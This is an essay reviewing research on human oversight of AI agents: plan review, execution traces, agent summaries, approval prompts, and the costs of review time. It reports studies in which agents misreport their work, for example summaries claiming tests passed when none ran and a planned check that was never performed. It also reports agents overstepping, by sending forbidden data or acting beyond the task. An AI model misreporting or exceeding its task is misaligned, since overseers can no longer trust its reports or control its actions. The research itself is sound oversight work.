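Even rare mistakes add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 97.8% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake only 80% of the time. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people deal with such failures. The participants typically read through the agent's history from the beginning, found the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo the later steps. In an experiment with 48 participants, stopping for checks along the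 way cut the time to finish by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The paper describes agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks, and more reliable agents need fewer stops.

Depending on the system, the manager may see a plan before the work starts, a log of the steps taken, a summary written by the agent, or a request to approve one action.

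### Plans that look right

If the invoice agent listed its steps beforehand, the manager could notice that none of them involved the warehouse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. The study gave 248 crowdworkers six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit-card bill or booking a flight. An agent wrote a numbered plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half, assigned independently, could approve or correct each action as the agent worked.

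Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. On average, participants' trust was calibrated for 50% of plans, the same score they would have got by trusting all six. The published averages show that the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of both the good plans and the flawed ones.

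This measure can mislead because it compares people's belief about the outcome with the quality of the plan. The credit-card plan had a middling rating, but the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time without human help, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The travel plan had the top rating, but the agent succeeded only 6% of the time without help because it kept choosing an unsuitable itinerary. A study should ask about the plan and the outcome separately, then compare the first answer with the plan's quality and the second with the actual result.

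Letting people edit the plans did not improve results overall. One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Editing raised the success rate on that task from 0% to 10–13%. But people also changed plans that needed no changes, and success on an alarm-setting task fell from about 92% to 78%. He and colleagues would have missed this harm if they had tested only flawed plans. Correcting actions during execution raised success on the travel task from about 5% to 23%. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no human involvement and 56% when people could both edit plans and correct actions. Involvement also made the work more demanding and participants less confident.

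The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The participants had little at stake, and the currency flaw depended on a rule in the study's own software. The finding about trust may stay relevant for longer, because newer models also write tidy plans, and tidiness was apparently enough to make the flawed plans convincing.

Professionals may not read plans closely either. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or clicked through the review. One described pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The researchers then built a tool that displays a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on each part. Sixteen developers tried both this tool and a coding agent's ordinary planning mode. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes on review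 and revision with the tool, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary mode. With the tool, they also made more requests for tests or other evidence (20 against 6) and more corrections or additions to the software's requirements (15 against 7).

Felder and colleagues also checked whether the agents did what the reviewers asked. Among requests that entered the accepted plans and could be checked, agents carried out 31 of 33 with the tool and 11 of 18 with the ordinary planning mode. One developer asked for a final comparison with every requirement, and the agent added this step to the plan but never performed it. A firm could use the same measure for invoices by counting how often the agent opens the delivery record after a manager adds that step to its plan.

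These counts don't show that longer reviews catch more mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors and the two sets of requests differed. All 32 programs passed every test of the required behaviour, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. Fifteen of the 16 developers said the new tool helped them better understand what the agent would do, but they did not score significantly higher on a comprehension quiz. A study of plan review should therefore quiz reviewers as well as ask them how well they understood.

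### Reading the execution trace

Reviewers can't tell from a plan which step went wrong during the work, but they might be able to find it in an execution trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent's standard trace combined descriptions of its actions with summaries and screenshots.

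One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. On another task, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. A trace can include the agent's own account of its actions, which needs checking as much as its answer does.

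The second study tested three shorter views of an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had looked reasonable. The study used different tasks for each view, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

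For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this redesigned view and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table were calculated from the published averages.

| Outcome | Standard trace | Redesigned view |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
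| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The redesign didn't help people catch more errors. It led to two more correct judgments because nobody rejected right answers any more. More worryingly, people's confidence no longer helped identify which of the answers they accepted were wrong. With the standard trace, they were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a firm could have sent doubtful approvals to a second reviewer. With the redesigned view, they were about equally sure of both.

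The green ticks beside requirements marked complete may have caused the rise in false confidence. The ticks followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as complete also got one. But the estimate of that rise is based on 11 missed errors with each view, and its 95% interval runs from almost zero to nearly two standard deviations. The saving in time could be due to chance. Many participants redid the tasks in a browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the views.

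Some errors are easier to notice because they cause a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that produced either correct code, a defect that made automatic checks fail, or a silent defect that passed them. Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. The error in the pump invoice is also silent, because the invoice passes the check against the purchase order.

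Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between reviewers' own sense of how careful they are, what they do, and whether they catch the problem. Some participants ran generic checks that turned up no evidence of the defect. In the same way, a manager could spend five minutes on the purchase order, the supplier's file and the agent's trace without opening the one document that reveals the error. Researchers who plant an error should decide beforehand what evidence would expose it, then record whether the manager looked at that evidence and understood it. The firm can make the delivery record easier to find if the manager never opened it, but a more prominent link won't help if the manager opened it and still approved twelve pumps.

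### What the agent's summary leaves out

Many reviewers read only the agent's summary of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. When the researchers gave another model only the summary and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log, its average F1 score was 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

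These numbers mostly reflect how short the summaries are. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary had four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. A manager needs only the facts that would change the decision, such as the agent's failure to open the delivery record. A more useful measure would be how many summaries mentioned that failure among the 34 wrong recommendations on goods invoices.

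Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether summaries describe what an agent planned instead of what it did. They converted the plan, the log and the summary into sequences of six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

repair index = share of the summary's sequence found in the plan − share found in the log

where matching actions must be in the same order but may have others between them. A positive index means that the summary resembles the plan more than the work. The median was zero, and 39% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records had a positive index. The further an agent departed from its plan, the higher the index tended to be (a correlation of 0.55).

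The formula guarantees part of that correlation. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in its summary that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index can't be positive. Better evidence comes from the sessions that departed furthest from their plans, where summaries typically resembled the plan more than the log. But the index compares only types of action. It would treat opening a purchase order and opening a delivery record as the same, so it can't show whether a particular statement is false.

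The study has no reliable figure for false or unsupported statements. A model checked each claim against the log, but its verdicts agreed poorly with a person's (kappa = 0.19) and usually erred in the agent's favour. In one hand-checked example, the summary stated that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through test files. A firm could have two people check a sample of its agent's summaries for this kind of claim, such as "delivery confirmed" when the agent never opened a delivery record.

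Reading the plan as well as the summary may not show a manager what the agent did. Felder and colleagues point out that some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues reviewed the code less because they assumed the agent had followed its plan. If the summary also follows the plan, the two will match even if the agent did something else.

### Approving one action at a time

An approval prompt usually shows only the next action, which may look harmless without the steps that led to it. Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Later the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file, report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent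 copied raw invoice rows into the file.

The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers each decide on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The first, a conventional prompt, briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of all the steps in time order. The fourth, called a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence, for example that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

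The unsafe approval rate is the share of forbidden requests that people approved, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of permitted requests that they approved.

| Interface | Unsafe approvals | Legitimate approvals | Median time | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 0.210 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 0.187 |
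| Instructions and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 0.164 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 0.143 |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing people more information. Comparing the log with the ledger isolates the effect of organising that information, which is uncertain. After adjustment, the ledger's unsafe approval rate was 7.9 points lower than the log's, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Its legitimate approval rate was 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. The researchers did not register the analysis in advance, and the paper doesn't describe the assignment to interfaces as random.

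The unsafe approval rate would be misleading by itself, because a reviewer who refused every request would score 0%. Participants with the ledger also refused more legitimate requests, 17 of 120 compared with 10 of 120 for those with the conventional prompt. In signal-detection terms, they were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones (d′ was 1.77 rather than 1.26), but also more inclined to refuse (the criterion c was 0.19 rather than 0.75). If participants with the conventional prompt had been equally inclined to refuse but no better at telling requests apart, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe requests, which is most of the way down to the ledger group's rate, but only about 79% of legitimate ones.

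Combining the two rates into overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because accuracy also depends on how common forbidden requests are. In the study, accuracy was 68.3% with the conventional prompt and 80.8% with the ledger. If only one request in 50 were forbidden and the approval rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 90.7% with the conventional prompt and 85.6% with the ledger. In 1,000 requests, the ledger would stop about six more forbidden actions and block about 57 more legitimate ones. If a forbidden action costs €4,000 and a needless refusal €150, like the payments and holds in the earlier example, the ledger would prevent about €24,700 in losses and cause about €8,600 in delays. It could still be the better choice despite its lower accuracy, although people would probably catch a smaller share of forbidden requests if they were this rare.

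Time and confidence are also hard to interpret without approval rates. People using the fastest interface approved more than half of the forbidden requests. Reviews with the ledger took twice as long, which would add nearly five hours per 1,000 requests if the medians were typical. The ledger also had the best Brier score, but mostly because its users made more correct decisions. The score can't show how confident people were when they approved forbidden requests, which is where the redesigned trace did its harm. Studies should report confidence separately for those approvals.

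The ledger showed no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. The numbers are small, but these are the cases where a reviewer most needs help. The ledger's statements about consequences were always correct in this experiment, and wrong ones might mislead people, as the green ticks perhaps did.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of supervising an agent, including setting rules in advance, which might reduce the number of prompts. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved every action themselves blocked 60% of those seven. Those who had a model approve some actions and refer the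 rest to them blocked 54%. Those who first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, blocked 40%.

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made a request. When the agent then asked about an action beyond its task, they approved 67% of the requests, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The 67% leaves out requests that a "never" rule blocked before anyone saw them, but the rules group still had a lower overall blocking rate when those were counted. Yan added people to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, but the original sample showed the same pattern. Participants reported high control with all three designs, so asking managers whether they feel in control could miss such a difference.

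Some of the actions that Yan counted as overreach may have been welcome. For example, 88% of the people who decided on every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for the call or forbidden it, whereas in the auditor example the user had forbidden sending anything except totals. A firm needs to write down what its agent may do before it counts unsafe approvals. Otherwise, if the invoice agent emails a supplier about the missing pumps, managers may disagree about whether it showed initiative or broke procedure.

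## Time-to-action: how fast managers decide and what speed costs

People who used the ledger interface approved fewer forbidden requests than people with a conventional prompt, but took twice as long over each request. Firms usually buy agents to save time, so they will want to know whether a slower review is worth it. They can't judge that from the time between opening a recommendation and clicking a button alone, although that is the easiest time to measure.

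### Seven hours for ninety seconds of work

For the pump invoice, time-to-action, from the recommendation's arrival to the payment, might divide up like this:

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The recommendation arrives at 9:00 and the manager opens it at 11:30 | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Reading and checking | The manager reads the summary and looks at the purchase order | 70 seconds |
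| Deciding | The manager hesitates, then clicks "approve" | 20 seconds |
| Carrying out | The payment leaves with the 16:00 bank run | about 4 hours 30 minutes |

The whole process takes seven hours, of which the manager works for 90 seconds. A better summary that halved the manager's time would save two and a half hours over 200 invoices, but it would not get the supplier paid any sooner, because the bank's payment run would still go out at 16:00. A study should therefore report both elapsed time, which matters to the supplier, and working time, which matters to the manager.

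Office software usually records when a recommendation arrived, when someone opened it and when they clicked, but not when they stopped reading and started deciding. Most studies therefore report reading and deciding as one figure, which also depends on when timing starts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared word by word and timing started only after the last word appeared, so anyone who read along had already done much of the reading. Participants still took much longer to respond after the most persuasive explanations, and their decisions were no more accurate.

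### Counting the time it takes to fix mistakes

Suppose a manager takes 6 minutes to decide on an invoice without the agent and 1.5 minutes with it, and each mistake takes 30 minutes to fix. The time to a correct outcome is the decision time plus the time spent fixing mistakes.

| Who decides | Handling | Mistakes | Rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 1,200 minutes | 60 | 1,800 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
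| Manager and agent | 300 minutes | 42 | 1,260 minutes | 1,560 minutes |
| Agent alone, approved unread | 0 minutes | 40 | 1,200 minutes | 1,200 minutes |

With the agent, handling time falls by 75% but total time falls by only 48%. That is still a large saving, but a firm that cut its accounts staff by three-quarters would have too few people left to chase wrongful payments.

Approving everything unread is fastest overall if every mistake takes equally long to fix, but not if recovering a wrongful payment takes an hour and releasing a needless hold takes ten minutes. The manager's review leaves 12 wrongful payments and 30 needless holds, for a total of 1,320 minutes including the review itself. Unread approval leaves 20 of each, which take 1,400 minutes to fix.

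Rework is also easy to undercount. If nobody notices that two pumps are missing, nobody spends time fixing the mistake, and the office looks more efficient than one that finds its mistakes. Multiplying the number of mistakes found in an audit by the usual time to fix one gives a fairer estimate. The rework may also be done by someone else, such as the purchasing department, whose hours don't appear in the manager's figures.

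### Long delays and unfinished cases

Decision times are usually skewed, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If nine invoices take one minute each and a tenth takes 21, the mean is three minutes and the median is one. The median describes a typical invoice better, but the firm needs the mean to plan staffing, because the ten invoices take 30 minutes in total.

To compare groups, researchers often take logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of the longest ones and lets differences between groups be read as ratios. For example, a fall of 0.316 in the base-10 logarithm means that times were multiplied by 10^−0.316, or 0.48, so they roughly halved. Converting an average of logarithms back into minutes gives a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean for skewed times, so multiplying it by the number of invoices would underestimate the total time.

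Some cases are still open when a study ends. Statisticians call their decision times censored, because we know only that they are longer than the time observed. Leaving out these cases makes the process look faster than it is, since slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

Suppose the manager escalates ten invoices. Purchasing answers four after one day and two after three days. Two more are still open after five days, and the manager escalated the last two only a day before the study ended. The six answered cases have a median of one day. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who outlive a study, uses all ten. The standard Kaplan–Meier method multiplies, for each time at which a case closes,

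1 − (cases closed at that time / cases still open and under observation just before it)

After one day, 1 − 4/10, or 60%, of the cases are still open. Two cases then leave the calculation because their observation ended, so four remain. Two of these close on the third day, which leaves 0.6 × (1 − 2/4), or 30%, open. The share still open drops below half on day three, so the median is three days instead of one. The method assumes that cases still open when their observation ended would have closed at the same rate as similar cases. That assumption fails if, for example, the manager saves the hardest invoices for the last day.

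### Faster searches and copied mistakes

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, defined as the one with more cargo space for its length. Each person made five choices with either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. The typical choice took 3.4 minutes with the search engine and 1.6 minutes with the LLM tool. On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 92% and 95%.

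The researchers had picked the fifth choice because the LLM tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the cars. Accuracy on this choice was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the LLM. Of the 51 people using the LLM, 30 asked only one question, and 23 of those received a wrong answer and followed it. The 11 who asked four or more questions all received correct information and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried to check it. The search engine and LLM groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

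Whether the LLM saves time depends on how common such mistakes are. On the fifth choice, it saved roughly 1.8 minutes per person but led to 46 more mistakes per 100 people, so a mistake that takes more than about four minutes to fix cancels the time saved. If only one choice in 20 were like this, a mistake would have to take about 78 minutes to fix to cancel the saving. A 2023 model made this error about the car, and a newer one probably wouldn't.

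In a second experiment with 120 people, the tool highlighted numbers the model had low confidence in. Accuracy on the difficult choice rose from 26% without highlighting to 53% or 58%, depending on the design. People took somewhat longer, mainly because more of them asked a second question. Among those who began by asking the whole question at once, 15 of 31 with highlighting followed up, versus 2 of 19 without it. The extra time was mostly well spent, but checking was unusually likely to help in this experiment. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first one on the difficult choice, so a second question would normally get the right answer.

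### Security incidents at Microsoft's customers

Studies of real workplaces cover far more decisions but usually provide less evidence of whether those decisions were right. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied teams that investigate possible cyberattacks. All three worked for Microsoft, which makes the tool they studied, Security Copilot. It summarises incidents and suggests responses. The researchers compared 89 organisations that had adopted it with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents from 2024.

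From the third month after adoption, the adopters resolved incidents 30% faster relative to the comparison group. The published standard error gives a rough 95% range for this estimate, from almost no reduction in resolution time to about 50%. There was no significant difference in the first two months.

The organisations chose whether to buy the tool, and Bono and colleagues acknowledge that some may have hired more analysts or bought other software at the same time. The clock started when an analyst opened an incident, so time in the queue didn't count. The researchers left out the last 12 hours of data to deal with unfinished cases, and they excluded every incident that took more than 12 hours. Raising that limit to two days hardly changed the estimate. The main analysis also had a minimum time, and without it the estimate fell to 23% and was no longer statistically significant.

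The study did not measure whether analysts resolved incidents correctly, so an analyst who dismisses a real attack as a false alarm after two minutes improves the average time. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a year of fieldwork with an LLM agent in a security centre. The more the analysts shaped the agent's behaviour, the more comfortable they became trusting its output, and the more productive they were. The paper does not settle whether the agent became better suited to their work or they checked it less. Reopening a random sample of closed incidents would help to show which.

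### Twice the code for each reviewer

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its developers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counted the pull requests of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

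The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

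The company's overall speed figures hid part of this. He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved work to the finished change and tracked the 90th percentile, which only the slowest tenth of changes exceed. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes on which a human had commented, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. More of the work was skipping careful review, which had not become faster.

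The same could happen with invoices. Suppose a manager spends four minutes on each of 100 invoices. The firm then lets 60 of them through automatically, and the manager spends five minutes on each of the other 40. The average time per invoice falls from four minutes to two, although each remaining review takes a minute longer.

Automated reviewers can also distort how time-to-action is split between waiting and review. They often respond within seconds, so counting their first comment as the start of review would make the measured wait for a reviewer close to zero. He and colleagues instead measured review time from the first comment or review by another person. Measured this way, AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size.

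Developers did not undo a larger share of changes as output rose, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and the researchers had no data on defects or incidents. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The researchers estimated that AI raised output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level, in a company with unusually generous access to AI tools.

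### What a four-second approval shows

Managers who approve a recommendation within a few seconds have sometimes not reviewed it. A 150-word summary takes nearly 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, so a manager who sees it for the first time and approves it after four seconds has not read it. The manager has also not checked the quantity in the delivery record for the pumps against the invoice.

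But not every invoice needs those steps. The rent may be the same amount to the same landlord every month, and someone who has handled it for years can check both at a glance. A manager might also read ten recommendations in a list and click approve ten times, which produces one long decision time and nine very short ones. A code reviewer who approves without comment may have read every line and found nothing to say.

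An audit can show whether fast approvals were careless if it compares their error rate with the agent's error rate on the same kind of invoice. Suppose 80 of the manager's 180 approvals took less than ten seconds. If 16 of the 80 were wrong, they were no safer than approving the agent's recommendations unread, since 20% of all its recommendations were wrong. If only four were wrong, the manager was quick to approve recommendations that were mostly right, but still may not have read them. The agent is wrong on 5% of service invoices, so approving 80 of those unread would also let through about four mistakes.

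A long decision time doesn't prove that a manager was careful either, since the manager may have answered the phone or checked the wrong document. Records of screen activity can help here. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 people who worked with an LLM on three kinds of task: ranking survival equipment, summarising an article and planning a trip. The researchers had instructed the LLM to make plausible mistakes, and they looked for patterns of activity associated with keeping those mistakes in the final answer.

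In the article and trip tasks, some people scrolled steadily through the instructions near the start, before turning to the LLM. This was associated with low over-reliance and never appeared in the high over-reliance groups. When planning the trip, people who over-relied typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute and left the text unchanged. Those who relied less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. Hesitation was a poor sign of independence, because one group paused for a long time before asking the LLM a question and then accepted its wrong answer.

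These patterns are worth studying further, but they are not reliable enough for judging an individual. Liu and colleagues selected them from 154 groups of similar activity, and some were based on very few people. For invoices, a simple log of which documents the manager opened would be more useful.

Researchers who study reliance sometimes delete the fastest responses as signs of inattention. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, removed people who spent less than three seconds on at least three questions. This makes sense for paid volunteers who want to finish quickly, but a firm that did the same with its managers would remove the ones it most needs to know about.

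### Deciding against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues tested how time pressure affects people who receive AI advice. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by following logical rules. Some of them had a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each patient. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Prescribing a second-best medicine earned half a point for accuracy, and following the AI's advice counted as over-reliance when it recommended either a second-best or a wrong medicine.

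| Procedure | Time per patient, no timer → timer | Over-reliance, no timer → timer | Accuracy, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 seconds | – | 66% → 51% |
| Advice shown at once | 76 → 41 seconds | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% |
| Answer first, then advice | 79 → 55 seconds | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice at once followed many more flawed recommendations, yet their accuracy hardly fell, partly because half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point. People without AI lost much more accuracy, so the advice was most useful when time was short. Having people answer before they saw the advice kept over-reliance lower, but it took 14 seconds longer per patient and brought no significant gain in accuracy. A firm's choice between the two approaches would therefore depend on whether it looked only at over-reliance or only at speed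 and accuracy. The better choice depends on how much harm the AI's mistakes do, and the half-point scoring in this game may badly understate that harm for an accounts department.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked both with and without a timer. Once they had worked under time pressure, they stayed fast even after the timer was removed. If managers react the same way, habits from a month-end rush could last into quieter weeks, and comparing the two periods would miss part of the effect of time pressure.

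*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller shift in a pathology experiment with 28 participants. The weight they gave to AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit had no clear effect on how well people told good advice from bad. All of these tasks allowed at most a few minutes for each answer.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a longer task that was closer to a manager's work. They gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted town, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and asked for a written decision on whether the town should accept a company's offer. Each participant had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Graders gave points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and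 assessing the documents.

| GPT-4o available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the LLM from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it at the end, but not significantly higher than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, although no difference between individual groups was statistically significant. The evidence for the overall reversal is stronger. People without the LLM scored about three points higher with 30 minutes than with 10, while people who had it throughout scored only 1.2 points higher. They also remembered less of what the documents said than people who never had it.

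The scores measure how well people argued, and neither decision was the correct one. Still, the results suggest that asking managers to think before they see a recommendation may backfire unless they have enough time. The groups rated their own critical thinking almost equally, so asking managers whether they had enough time may not reveal the problem.

### Making people wait

Another approach is to deliberately slow people down so that they don't accept a recommendation too quickly. Researchers call designs that do this cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before LLMs were in wide use. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was right 75% of the time. Depending on the design, participants saw the suggestion after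 a 30-second wait, after they had answered, or only if they clicked for it.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people with one of these forcing designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. On the same meals, people who never saw the AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with a forcing design and 8% with immediate advice. Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without. The three designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that the 30-second wait worked better than a button.

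A 30-second wait on each of 200 invoices adds 100 minutes. If a mistake takes 30 minutes to fix, the wait has to prevent at least four more mistakes than it causes to save time. A one-percentage-point gain in accuracy would prevent only two. The wait could still be worthwhile on large invoices, where a wrongful payment costs far more than half an hour of work.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues list smaller obstacles, such as an extra click, among the ways to reduce reliance on AI. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental effort and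 make people perform worse.

A wait also doesn't make checking easier, and a manager can spend it reading email. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For the pump invoice, showing the quantity delivered beside the quantity billed would let the manager compare twelve with ten in a couple of seconds. A countdown on the "approve" button would take longer without showing the manager the delivery record.

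## Running a study inside a working organisation

A firm has to test its own managers to find out whether showing them the delivered quantity beside the billed one helps. Most participants in the experiments so far had no experience of the work, and their mistakes had no real consequences. Five study designs come closer to real working conditions, and a firm will usually need more than one.

| Design | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
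|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario experiment | Managers review prepared cases outside their real queue | Whether a new screen or procedure changes decisions | How carefully managers check when real payments depend on it |
| Silent running | The agent makes recommendations that nobody sees | How accurate the managers and the agent are separately | How managers respond to a recommendation |
| Randomised or staggered roll-out | Some managers get the agent before others, in random order | The overall effect on speed, cost and quality | Which wrong recommendations managers accepted, without an audit |
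| Analysis of override logs | Researchers count approvals and rejections in existing records | How often managers depart from the agent, and on what | Whether they were right to |
| Planted wrong recommendations | Researchers put known errors into the live queue | How many such errors managers catch in ordinary work | How often managers reject right recommendations |

The organisation-chart experiment was a scenario study. Its managers had the right jobs but didn't know the business behind the documents. A firm can do better by building scenarios from its own closed invoices, as long as the managers reviewing those invoices didn't handle them the first time.

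### Silent running and roll-outs

Silent running should come first, because once managers are used to the agent, the firm can no longer measure how they perform without it. For a month, the agent writes its recommendations to a file while managers process invoices as before, and an auditor works out the right answers for a random sample. In the invoice example, the firm would learn that managers alone are right 70% of the time and the agent 80%, and that 34 of the agent's 40 mistakes concern delivered goods. It should then fix the agent before testing anybody, because making the agent open the delivery record is cheaper than training managers to notice that it hasn't.

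Firms often roll out software in phases anyway. If a lottery sets the order, the managers still waiting are a fair comparison for those who have started. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 customer service workers began supervising an LLM agent, and 345 carried on without it. The agent handled a small share of chats, on standard problems, while a worker watched and could take over. Workers handled the rest themselves.

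On the standard problems, chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within a week didn't change significantly. On the chats that workers handled alone, ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had more attention to spare. Alibaba could detect this benefit because it randomised workers. If it had randomised chats instead, the same workers would have handled both groups of chats, and their extra attention would have raised ratings in the comparison group too.

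Even in a randomised trial, some comparisons aren't random. When monitoring software called in a worker because a customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats from the comparison group. When it called one in because the agent couldn't handle the problem, ratings were about the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers reached frustrated customers too late and then made less effort. That is plausible, and the workers sent fewer messages in those chats. But the researchers picked out these customers because they were already annoyed, and matching them with otherwise similar customers can't fully correct for that. Randomly varying how early the software calls in a worker would be a better test.

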